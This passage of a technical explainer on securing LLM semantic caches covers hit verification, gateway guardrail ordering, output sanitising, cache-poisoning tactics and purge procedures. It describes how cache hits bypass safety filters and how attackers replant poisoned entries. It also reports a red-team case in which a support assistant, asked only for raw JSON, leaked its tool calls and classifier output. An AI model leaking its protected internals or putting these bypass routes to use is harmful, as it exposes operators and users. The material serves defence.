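*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* tested a small model that reads the new question and the stored answer together and scores how well they fit. The cache served stored answers without a check when the similarity was above 0.97, treated anything below a lower limit as a miss, and used the model in between.

A perfect check would have raised the hit rate by up to 20.6 percentage points on the LMArena prompts and 27.9 on search queries, with no increase in errors. The model as downloaded raised it by at most 3.1 points on LMArena and did worse than a plain similarity threshold on search queries.

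Training the check on past hits from the same application, labelled right or wrong, made it better than the plain threshold in all 18 comparisons. The largest gains were 6.9 points on LMArena, 2.3 on search queries and 0.9 on Quora questions. Training still helped when nearly 30% of the labels were wrong, but it made the results worse on several years of real customer-support messages, where the proportion of valid matches changed over time. The check takes about 33 milliseconds.

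To defend against poisoning, this design would also need to check hits above 0.97, which it now serves unchecked. The query with the planted year scored 0.974, although that score came from a smaller version of e5.

### What vCache guarantees

*vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) handles ordinary errors differently, by letting the operator choose a maximum error rate, δ, and learning a separate matching rule for each stored question. When a match is too uncertain, the cache calls the model, compares the fresh answer with the stored one and records whether they agree. It uses these records to estimate how the chance of a correct match rises with similarity.

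Let *c* be the estimated probability that the stored answer is right for the new question, and *e* the probability that the cache calls the model anyway. A fresh answer counts as correct by definition, so the overall chance of a correct reply is *e* + (1 − *e*)*c*. For this to be at least 1 − δ, the cache needs

*e* ≥ (1 − δ − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Suppose δ is 2% and *c* is 95%. Then *e* must be at least 0.03/0.05 = 0.6, so the cache calls the model for 60% of such questions and serves the stored answer for 40%. Since 5% of those stored answers are wrong, 2% of all replies are wrong. If *c* is 98% or more, the cache can always serve the stored answer. Because *c* is only an estimate, the real system deliberately uses a pessimistic value.

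The guarantee limits errors as a share of all requests, not of cache hits. In this example, the overall error rate is 2%, but someone who receives a stored answer has a 5% chance of getting a wrong one.

"Correct" also means the stored answer agrees with what the model would write now, whether or not that answer is true. *Many Steps into One* (2026) rebuilt a vCache-style cache for a task in which the model was right only 8–38% of the time. Measured against the true answers, 62–92% of the cache's hits were wrong.

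In the tests by Schroeder and colleagues, vCache stayed within its error limit and had up to 12.5 times the hit rate of a cache with one fixed threshold. But its caution can make it miss many hits. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) found that with a 1% limit on LMArena prompts, vCache made only about half the errors it was allowed and had a hit rate of 6.7%. An alternative method in the same paper reached 8.5%. *MVR-cache* (2026) also reports more hits than vCache under the same limit. Its method divides each prompt into segments and compares those, but requires training a model to choose the segments.

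*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* measured an even lower hit rate for vCache, 1.2% at the same limit. Each entry needs at least four recorded comparisons before the cache can use it. This test stored every request as a new entry, which spread the comparisons for one question over many entries. The algorithm in the vCache paper creates a new entry only when the stored answer turns out not to fit.

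The guarantee depends on the assumptions that requests are independent draws from one stable source and that an S-shaped curve describes how similarity relates to correctness. An attacker breaks the first assumption by choosing which requests to send.

The waiting period could still hinder an attack. If ordinary users' queries are the first to match a poisoned entry, the model's fresh answers will contradict it, and the cache will learn not to use it. But an attacker could send several variations of the poisoning query first. The model would give the same false answer to each, and the cache would record each match as evidence that the entry is reliable. Schroeder and colleagues did not test vCache against such an attacker.

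## Sanitising stored output

A stored answer can fit the new question and still do damage, depending on the program that receives it. A web page may run a script in the answer, and a database may carry out a command in it. Sanitising means removing or neutralising the parts of a text that the receiving program would treat as instructions.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security advice, warns in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* against passing a model's output to other components without enough checking. Users can steer the output through their prompts, so passing it on unchecked gives them indirect access to those components. OWASP advises developers to treat the model as they would any other user.

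Unsanitised output is more dangerous when the cache is shared. If a user gets a chatbot to write a script into its reply, the script would normally run only in that user's browser. Once the reply is cached, the script can run in the browser of anyone whose question matches. The application therefore has to treat a cached answer as untrusted input every time it is used, even though the application's own model wrote it.

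El Yadini (2026), in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, describes a customer-support assistant whose defences checked users' questions but not its replies. Its system prompt told it not to discuss itself, and the first 129 attempts to make it do so failed. The testers then stopped asking for information and asked only for a format, raw JSON. Attempt 131 produced the first leak, and the assistant went on to reveal its tool calls, internal support procedures and the output of its own safety classifier. El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable fix. The test didn't involve a cache, but a shared cache could have stored a leaked reply and returned it to a customer who asked an ordinary question.

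### When a hit skips the safety filter

Many gateways offer a safety filter, or guardrail, that blocks banned content. The order of the components determines whether the filter examines a cached answer.

WSO2's *Policy execution order* describes a commercial gateway that passes each request through a list of policies from first to last, then passes the model's response back through them from last to first. Any policy can answer the request itself, in which case the gateway skips the remaining policies and sends that answer straight to the user. The cache in WSO2's *Semantic Caching* is a policy that returns a stored answer immediately when it finds a match.

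If an operator puts a guardrail first and the cache second, the cache saves the model's answer after a miss before the guardrail can block it. Blocking the answer protects the first user, but the next person to ask the question gets it from the cache. With the cache first, the guardrail checks each answer before the cache stores it, but it doesn't check a new question that hits the cache.

The table applies WSO2's rules to three orders. It assumes that each guardrail checks both questions and answers, and that the cache saves an answer when the response reaches it.

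| Order of policies | New question checked on a hit? | Answer checked before storage? | Stored answer checked again on a hit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail, cache | Yes | No | No |
| Cache, guardrail | No | Yes | No |
| Guardrail, cache, guardrail | Yes | Yes | No |

No order rechecks a stored answer, so the application has to do that itself after the gateway replies.

Streaming, in which the user receives the answer piece by piece, can change whether a guardrail checks an answer before it is cached. WSO2 lets operators attach policies to the application's proxy and to the model provider. According to WSO2's *Guardrail execution order*, a complete response passes through the provider's policies first, but a streamed one passes through the proxy's first. With a guardrail on the proxy and a cache on the provider, the cache would store checked answers when streaming is on and unchecked ones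 when it is off.

### The order in other gateways

API7, which sells a commercial version of the APISIX gateway, warns about the same problem in *Test Semantic AI Cache Isolation Before Sharing Responses* (2026). Version 3.10.3 ran the cache ahead of several moderation plugins, so the gateway could return a cached response before they ran. API7 advises operators to test cache hits and misses, blocked questions and answers, filter timeouts, and streaming.

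In Azure API Management, the cache lookup belongs in the inbound section, which handles requests, and the store step belongs in the outbound section, which handles responses. Microsoft's example stores the answer first and then runs the outbound policies inherited from a broader level, such as the whole company. If the safety filter is one of those policies, the cache saves the answer before the filter checks it. Moving the store step to the end of the outbound section fixes this.

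An Azure filter in the inbound section checks only questions by default, but a separate setting makes it check answers too. Microsoft's documentation for these policies doesn't specify which outbound policies run after a cache hit. Microsoft's set-up guide recommends tracing a test request to confirm that the cache works, and an operator could use the same trace to see whether the filter ran.

Higress, Alibaba's open-source gateway, runs its cache plugin in the authentication phase with priority 10. Its safety plugin, described in Higress' *AI Content Security*, runs in a different phase with priority 300. Priorities only order plugins within a phase, so the higher number doesn't make the safety plugin run first. Authentication normally comes early, so a cache hit probably returns before the safety plugin checks the question. The safety plugin's checks on questions and answers are both off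 by default. Alibaba's commercial gateway similarly runs the cache in the authentication stage and the filter described in Alibaba Cloud's *AI content moderation* in the default stage.

LiteLLM, another open-source gateway, runs guardrails before or after the model call, according to LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail*. That leaves it unclear whether they run on a cache hit, when there is no model call. LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* covers authentication, rate limits and routing, but doesn't show where the response cache or the guardrails run. An operator has to test the order, which may also reveal bugs. For example, LiteLLM's developers fixed guardrails that didn't run on complete (non-streaming) answers, according to CodSpeed's *fix(proxy): model-level guardrails not executing for non-streaming post_call*.

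Portkey, a commercial gateway, checks a streamed answer only after the user has received all of it, then sends the verdict in one extra chunk. An application that caches the answer as soon as the text ends would store it before the verdict arrives.

Status codes can cause a similar mistake. Portkey returns code 246 when an answer fails a check but the operator's settings still allow it through. Web software conventionally treats codes from 200 to 299 as success, so a cache that accepts the whole range would store the failed answer. Apache APISIX avoids this by caching only responses with code 200.

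Google Cloud's SemanticCacheLookup policy exposes the stored answer and a cache-hit marker as variables. Google suggests using them for analytics, but an operator could also use them to send cached answers to a filter, as long as the filter runs before the reply is sent.

### Web pages and Markdown

Suppose a cache stores this answer to a question about refunds:

`Refunds take 14 days. <img src="https://tracker.example/p.png">`

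In a text message, the reader only sees a correct sentence followed by some odd characters. But if the same answer appears in a web page, the browser treats the part in angle brackets as an instruction to fetch a picture from tracker.example. Even if the picture is a single transparent pixel, the request gives the attacker's server the reader's network address and the time they read the answer.

A script could do much more, because the browser would run it as part of the site. The script could read the reader's conversation or act through their account. The image is more limited in a cached answer than in a fresh one. OWASP describes an attack in which hidden instructions make a website summariser send private content to an attacker's server. The model can do this because it reads the private content while writing the answer. The image's address in a cached answer is already fixed, so the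 image alone can't carry a later reader's messages.

The basic control is output encoding, which replaces characters that have a special meaning in the destination. In HTML, `<` becomes `&lt;` and `>` becomes `&gt;`. The browser then displays the brackets as text and doesn't fetch the picture.

HTML encoding alone is not enough for chatbots that write Markdown, a notation that the application converts to HTML. In Markdown, the same picture is `![map](https://tracker.example/p.png)`. This contains no angle brackets, so encoding leaves it unchanged, and the converter then turns it into a working image tag.

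The application should therefore convert the Markdown and then filter the resulting HTML. The filter should use an allow-list, which keeps a few harmless tags, such as those for paragraphs, lists and bold text, and removes everything else. A list of banned tags is weaker because it lets through anything its author forgot. Links and images need a second allow-list of approved addresses. OWASP also recommends a strict content security policy, a set of rules that tells the browser which sites may supply scripts and other content. The policy limits the damage if the filter misses something.

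A text filter may check an address without examining the file it leads to. Cloudflare's guardrails, for example, check the addresses that image models return but don't fetch the files. Even if a filter did fetch the file, its result could become outdated, because an attacker can replace the image after the cache has stored its address. Serving images only from the application's own server prevents this replacement.

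### Program code

Encoding makes a computer treat text as data, so it can't make code safe for a developer who wants to run it. A cached program may still contain a hidden flaw or install a malicious package.

OWASP warns that models sometimes invent package names, and that developers who try to install them may download malware. An attacker can register an invented name and publish malware under it. A cache makes the attack more worthwhile by giving the same invented name to everyone who asks a similar question.

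A coding tool should check each package name against a list of approved packages, both when it stores an answer and when it returns it, since an attacker may have registered an unclaimed name in between. The list doesn't help with flaws in the code itself, which need review and testing. Applications should also never pass a stored answer directly to a system command line or to functions such as Python's `eval`, which run text as code.

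### Database queries

Suppose an application caches the database queries that its model writes. Customer 17 asks for "my orders", and the model writes:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 17`

If customer 42 asks the same question and gets a cache hit, this query fetches customer 17's orders. No attacker is involved, and the query contains nothing a filter would flag as dangerous.

A parameterised query leaves a gap for the value:

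`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = ?`

The application fills the placeholder with the number of the customer who is currently signed in. The database treats this value as data, so a command inside it can't change the query. OWASP recommends such parameterised queries for every database operation that involves model output.

Parameters protect only the values in a query. In another OWASP example, a user asks a chatbot to delete every table in a database, and the application runs the resulting query without checking it. Parameters wouldn't help there, because the query needs no values from the user. The application should accept only approved kinds of query, such as reads from certain tables, and run them through a read-only database account. The database should also enforce the current user's permissions, in case the stored query omits the customer number.

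### Tool calls

An agent's stored answer may contain a tool call, such as an instruction to issue a refund. In an example from OWASP, a chatbot passes its reply directly to an extension with administrative functions, which causes the extension to shut down for maintenance.

Schema validation checks the form of a tool call. A schema for a refund tool might require an eight-digit order number and an amount of no more than €100. Validation rejects calls with unknown tools or impossible amounts, but a stored call to refund €80 on a real order passes no matter who triggers it.

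Content filters don't solve this either. Azure's filter can examine tool traffic, but its built-in harm categories are hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, which don't cover an unwanted refund.

The application therefore needs to authorise every action afresh. Before it issues the refund, it should check that the current user owns the order, has permission to request a refund and actually asked for one. For payments and deletions, it should also ask the user to confirm. A permission check alone would not have stopped the trading agent's stock sale, because the user whose account it used was allowed to sell shares.

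The simplest policy is to cache explanations but run tools again for each request. API7 recommends keeping requests that involve tools out of semantic caches unless a review of the application shows that reuse is safe. This loses some of the savings from caching, although an operator could still cache the results of harmless lookups, such as public opening hours.

### Why cleaning once is not enough

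The right way to clean an answer depends on where it will appear, so cleaning it once before storage, though seemingly efficient, can cause problems when it is reused. If the cache stores "R&D" in HTML form, as `R&amp;D`, the extra characters will show up in a text message, or on a web page that encodes its text again. A developer might fix the display by turning off the page's encoding, which would let the browser run any script in a stored answer that the first cleaning missed.

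An answer cleaned for a plain-text chat may still contain HTML, which is harmless there. If a company later uses the same answer in an email, the customer's mail program may run any scripts in it. OWASP lists marketing emails as one route for such scripts. It is safer to store the original text and encode it for its destination each time it is used.

Rules about content also change. An operator may remove a site from the list of approved addresses after someone else buys its domain, or install a filter that catches a new kind of attack. Entries that passed the old rules stay in the cache.

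Running the filter on every cache hit catches entries stored under older rules, but it adds delay. A faster method is to record the version of the rules with each entry and check the entry again only when that version is out of date. If an entry gets 1,000 hits between rule changes, it needs one new check instead of 1,000. This works for rules that depend only on the answer. The application still has to check the user's permissions on every hit.

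Safety filters can have their own caches. NVIDIA's *Memory Model Cache* describes one that saves the results of calls to safety models and reuses them when the same prompt goes to the same model. If an operator updates a safety model without changing its name, the cache could keep returning the old model's results, so the operator should clear the cache with each update.

### Keeping the original for investigators

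Cleaning can also destroy evidence. If an application deletes a suspicious link before storing an answer, investigators lose an address that could connect the answer to other poisoned entries. Some gateways can keep such text, such as Kong, whose *AI Azure Content Safety Policy* has a setting that logs the original content of blocked questions and answers.

Guardrail logs also need protection. In March 2026, LiteLLM (2026) disclosed that its guardrail logs could contain API keys, which are passwords for programs, in readable form. This happened when a custom guardrail returned the whole request and LiteLLM logged it. Administrators with access to spending logs and anyone with access to the monitoring system could see the keys. Operators should keep only the fields an investigation needs and restrict who can read them.

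The log viewer should also show stored answers as encoded text. If it displays them as web pages, a malicious script could run in the investigator's browser, which may have far more access than a customer's.

### False answers in clean prose

Sanitising removes dangerous elements such as code and links but leaves false claims in place. The false advice from Wu, Wang and colleagues that a low dose of aspirin "is safe for children" contains no tags, links, code or commands, so encoding leaves it unchanged and it passes every allow-list. Doctors generally avoid giving aspirin to children because of its link to Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness.

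Their phishing example, a sentence that recommends a shopping site, is a partial exception. An allow-list that checks only links would miss an address written as plain text, which the reader could still type into a browser. A filter that searches the whole text for addresses could catch it.

The aspirin answer needs a check on its content, such as a staff review before it enters a shared cache, though the reviewer still has to know that the advice is wrong. For such reviews, Traefik's *Semantic Cache* recommends a set-up in which an internal route fills the cache and the public route can only read from it.

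## Expiry, tracing and purging

Some poisoned entries will get past every check, so an operator also has to limit how long they last and be able to find and remove them.

### How long a poisoned entry lasts

A cache removes an entry either to make room for new ones (eviction) or because the entry has reached its time to live.

First-in-first-out eviction removes the oldest entries. A 1,000-entry cache that takes two new entries a second replaces its whole contents in about 500 seconds, however often users hit any one entry. According to GPTCache's *Manager* reference page, the library by default clears a fifth of the cache's maximum size at a time. In this example it would remove the 200 oldest entries whenever the cache filled up, so an entry would last between 400 and 500 seconds.

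Least-recently-used eviction removes the entries that have gone longest without a hit, so victims keep a poisoned entry in the cache by asking a question that matches it. If new entries are the only other activity in the example, one hit every 400 seconds keeps the entry there indefinitely. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested GPTCache with first-in-first-out eviction, but the library's documentation lists least-recently-used as the default.

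vLLM's prefix cache also works this way, and evicts blocks only when a new request needs the memory. In *How to adjust prefix-caching timeout*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user describes requests with the same system prompt that kept producing endless repetition. The fault stopped when the user slightly changed the prompt. The user suspected the cache but found no setting for an expiry time, and a support bot replied that none exists.

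A fixed time to live removes an entry at a set age, however often it is used. If one matching request arrives every two seconds, a poisoned entry that lasts 10 seconds reaches about 5 requests, and one that lasts 24 hours reaches 43,200. The table also gives the cost to the operator, assuming that each expiry leads to one miss, after which the cache stores a new entry.

| Time to live | Requests exposed, one every 2 seconds | Hit rate, one request every 2 seconds | Hit rate, one request a minute |
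|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5 | 83% | 14% |
| 10 minutes | 300 | 99.7% | 91% |
| 24 hours | 43,200 | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |

Expiring entries after 10 seconds barely reduces the benefit of caching a very popular question but removes most of the benefit for a rarer one. Operators should also check that a hit doesn't reset the expiry timer, because victims' requests could then keep a poisoned entry in the cache, as they do under least-recently-used eviction.

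### Competing entries

The last two requirements in the attack by Wu, Wang and colleagues are to overcome competing entries and to keep the poisoned entry in the cache.

A genuine cache entry can block the attack in two ways. If it resembles the attacker's query, the cache returns the genuine answer without calling the model, so the application stores nothing. If it resembles the target query more closely than the poisoned entry does, later users receive the genuine answer. The attacker can recognise both problems from the replies. GPTCache has an option that skips the lookup but still stores the new answer, which avoids only the first problem.

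The attack's success depended much less on the number of cached queries, which ranged from none to 5,000, than on how similar they were to the target. A few genuine answers to closely related questions therefore protect a target better than many answers to unrelated ones.

An attacker can wait for a competing entry to leave the cache or push it out by asking many unrelated questions. Under first-in-first-out eviction, once the first of these questions has left the cache, every older entry has left too. The attacker can check whether that question has left by asking it again.

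Suppose the cache holds *N* entries and other users add *r* entries a second. To clear a competing entry within *t* seconds, the attacker needs at most about

*N* − *rt*

filler questions. With 1,000 entries and two additions a second, that means 1,000 questions to clear it at once, 500 over 250 seconds, and none for an attacker who waits 500 seconds. Wu, Wang and colleagues found a similar, roughly linear relationship in a simulation in which 500 users sent about two requests a second. Larger caches cost more to clear, and busier ones cost less because ordinary traffic does some of the work.

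Flooding works less well against least-recently-used eviction, because each request for a popular genuine answer renews it. If users request it every two seconds, the attacker has to add hundreds of entries between requests to evict it. Limiting the size of each namespace also helps, and FerroCache, a small open-source cache, can do this so that a busy tenant can't push out another tenant's entries.

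### Inserting the entry again

Under least-recently-used eviction, the attacker can keep a poisoned entry in the cache by resending the same query. Under first-in-first-out eviction or a fixed time to live, resending the query while the entry is still there produces a hit but doesn't extend the entry's life, so the attacker has to resend the query after the entry has gone.

In the 1,000-entry example, one query every 500 seconds comes to about 173 a day. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that the attacker needs fewer queries when the cache is larger and more when traffic is heavier. In the settings they plotted, with caches of 500 to 2,000 entries, the attacker needed less than one query a minute.

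With Alibaba's default lifetime of 10 seconds, the team estimates that an attacker would need about 8,600 queries a day, which would cost about $0.90 at 1,000 tokens each. At the same price, 173 queries would cost about two cents, so the shorter lifetime multiplies the attacker's cost by 50 but still leaves it under a dollar.

That estimate leaves out competition from other users. After each expiry, the next person to ask the question determines what the cache stores. Suppose genuine requests arrive at random, on average one every two seconds, and the attacker's answer reaches the cache two seconds after the old entry expires. The chance that nobody else asks in that time is *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or about 37%. If someone does ask, their genuine entry can outrank the poisoned one until it expires. When entries expire quickly, it is therefore harder to keep a popular question poisoned than a rare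 one, though poisoning a rare question affects fewer people.

Request limits make the attack harder still because the attacker needs more accounts. The team's simulated users could each send 40 requests every three hours, or 320 a day, so an attacker would need 27 accounts to send 8,600 queries a day.

Short expiry limits how long a poisoned entry can do harm after the attacker stops planting it. It doesn't stop an attacker who keeps replanting the entry, although thousands of repeated queries are easier to notice than one. It also destroys the evidence within seconds unless the application keeps a separate log.

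### Signs of a poisoned entry

One warning sign is a query that recurs each time an entry expires, even if it comes from several accounts. Another is an account that suddenly asks hundreds of unrelated questions, most of which miss the cache.

Repeated rejections by a hit check are also useful evidence that an entry is poisoned, although a single rejection is not. Suppose a check rejects 5% of valid hits and 90% of poisoned ones. After 20 hits, a valid entry would average one rejection and a poisoned entry 18. False alarms can cluster on one entry because each check reads the same stored text, so a high count is a reason to inspect the entry rather than delete it automatically.

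Operators can also test popular questions on a schedule by asking each one twice, once normally and once without the cache, and comparing the answers. This can find ordinary caching errors as well as attacks, but it misses false answers that the model also gives without the cache.

### Records to keep in advance

An operator can trace an attack only if the application has recorded who created each entry and who received it.

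| Record | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|
| Entry ID, namespace and namespace version | Delete one entry or retire a whole set |
| Full question, answer and embedding | Find related entries and steering text |
| Account, session and network address | Find other entries from the same sender |
| Documents and tools used, with their versions | Find other answers from the same source |
| Model, system prompt and results of checks | Reproduce the answer and see which check failed |
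| Times of creation, expiry and deletion | Work out how long people were exposed |
| User, time, question and entry ID for every hit | Notify the people who received the answer |

GPTCache's standard record contains the question, answer, embedding, session, creation time and last access. It has no field for the account or the source documents. Its function for reporting hits takes the user's question, the matching entry and their similarity, but not the user's identity. Operators have to add the missing fields themselves.

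The hit log should be separate from the cache so that it outlasts the entries. It contains people's questions, so operators should restrict access and delete old records on a schedule.

### The purge, step by step

1. Stop serving from the affected namespace and send its requests straight to the model. Stop writing to the namespace too, or the attacker can keep adding entries during the investigation.

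2. Preserve the evidence. Copy the entries, their metadata and the hit log to storage that the application can't change.

3. Find the poisoned entry and its near neighbours. Some gateways make the first part easy. Bifrost's *Clear cache entry by cache ID*, for example, describes an ID that the gateway includes with its response, so a user's report could lead directly to the entry. Then search around the target query with a looser threshold than usual. Neighbours that add extra text to a rewording of the target, as in the attacks that Zhang, Yao and colleagues studied, deserve a closer look.

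4. Trace other entries by the same sender or source. Attackers may use several accounts, so also search all stored answers for the same false claim, brand or web address. If a corrupted document caused the false answer, look for every answer that used it.

5. Delete the entries, or change the namespace version so that new requests can't match any of the old ones. Deletion keeps the good entries but misses any poisoned ones the search didn't find. A new version removes both from use.

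6. Block re-insertion before turning the cache back on. The operator can suspend the accounts, remove the corrupted document and allow only reviewed answers for the target query and its rewordings.

7. Ask the question again, in several wordings and from an ordinary account. Check that each answer is correct and see whether it came from the cache. A successful deletion message isn't enough. LangWatch's *Remove a cache entry* describes a request that returns the same reply whether or not the entry existed, so a mistyped name looks like a success.

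8. Notify the people who received the false answer, and give them the correct one. If the log doesn't identify them, the operator may have to notify everyone who used the service during the period of exposure.

The search in step 3 should start from the target query rather than from the poisoned entry. Suppose the target is at (1, 0) and two poisoned entries are at (4, 3) and (4, −3). Each has a similarity of 0.8 to the target, but their similarity to each other is only 7/25 = 0.28, so a search around one could easily miss the other.

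For answers based on documents, another post on tianpan.co (2026) recommends including a hash of the source document in the cache key. When the document changes, the old entries stop matching without a separate purge. Operators should still delete them, because they would match again if the corrupted version of the document were restored.

### Deletion functions in four products

| Software | Remove one entry | Remove everything |
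|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | Functions in the underlying stores | Clear the underlying stores |
| Redis | `DEL` or `UNLINK` | `FLUSHDB` for one database |
| Azure API Management | Delete it in the external cache | Clear the external cache |
| vLLM prefix cache | No function | Reset call, in development mode only |

In GPTCache, `flush()` saves the cache to disk instead of emptying it, so a poisoned entry will load again when the program restarts. The main interface has no function for deleting a single entry, and its `delete_session` function doesn't remove the embeddings in a similarity cache.

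An operator must use the lower-level functions to delete an entry fully. `mark_deleted` flags the stored question, `clear_deleted_data` removes flagged records, and the vector store has its own `delete`. GPTCache offers these functions for its Redis back ends too.

Redis can delete an entry by its key, but the operator has to find that key first. `FLUSHDB` is quicker but also erases any other data in the same database. `FT.DROPINDEX` deletes the search index but leaves the stored answers in place unless the operator adds the `DD` option. If the application then rebuilds the index over the same keys, the poisoned entry becomes searchable again.

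Azure API Management has policies for looking up and storing semantic cache entries, but neither deletes them. Its `cache-remove-value` policy removes an entry from the gateway's ordinary value cache and needs a known key. The semantic entries are in an external Redis-compatible cache, where the operator can delete them. Changing a `vary-by` value in the lookup policy also stops new requests from matching old entries, much like a new namespace version.

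vLLM has calls that reset its prefix, multimodal and encoder caches. Each clears a whole cache, and the prefix call leaves external caches alone unless the operator adds `reset_external=true`. The server reports success without checking that the reset worked.

These calls exist only in a development mode that, according to vLLM, "should never be enabled in production". The mode is dangerous partly because vLLM's API key leaves many of the server's sensitive endpoints unprotected. In production, restarting the server clears the local prefix cache but not external copies.

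vLLM also accepts a `cache_salt` with each request and mixes it into the hash of the first block. A new salt therefore changes every key in the chain and makes all the old blocks unreachable to requests that use it. This may be the easiest way to retire one customer's prefix cache. A user who asked in *Prefix Cache control* how to delete the blocks of a single chat learned only that vLLM evicts them automatically.

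### Copies that survive deletion

An application may have several caches. If a gateway checks an exact-match cache before a semantic one, people who repeat the exact question still get the poisoned answer after the semantic entry is deleted. Model providers may also hold copies. Google Cloud's *Delete a context cache* describes a separate request to the provider to remove stored context.

Replicas and backups can also bring back a deleted entry. FerroCache sends each deletion to all running servers, so operators should check an offline server before it rejoins. They should also avoid restoring a cache from a backup made during the attack.

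The operator can't delete an answer from a user's browser remotely. The operator can instruct the browser not to cache an answer by including a `no-store` header, but the header has to be included when the answer is first sent. It also doesn't remove text that the application has saved in a conversation history.

A false answer can keep causing harm through conversation histories, because many chatbots send earlier messages to the model with each new question. The model may then repeat it, and the application may cache the reply as a new entry. Operators should correct or remove the false message in affected conversations before turning caching back on for them.

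Zhang, Liu and colleagues warn that one hijacked response can redirect an agent's later planning and tool calls. The agent may also have saved the false answer in its long-term memory. The operator has to remove any saved copies and review what the agent did after the cache hit, because deleting a cached trading instruction, for example, doesn't cancel an order the agent has already placed.

### The surge after a full flush

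Emptying a cache sends all its traffic to the model. If the cache normally answers a share *h* of requests, the number of model calls rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *h*)

until the cache fills again. For the AWS assistant that answers a quarter of its questions from the cache, calls rise by a third. At the 87.6% hit rate in AWS's benchmark, they rise about eightfold, which could exceed the provider's rate limits or overload the operator's own servers.

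Clearing only the affected namespace keeps the surge in model calls smaller. If a full flush is necessary, the operator can switch namespaces back on one at a time. The application can also combine identical questions that arrive together in the same namespace, so that the model answers them only once.

An empty cache also helps the attacker, because it contains no genuine entries to compete with a poisoned one. Before reopening the cache, the operator should store reviewed answers to the most popular questions, starting with the one the attacker targeted.
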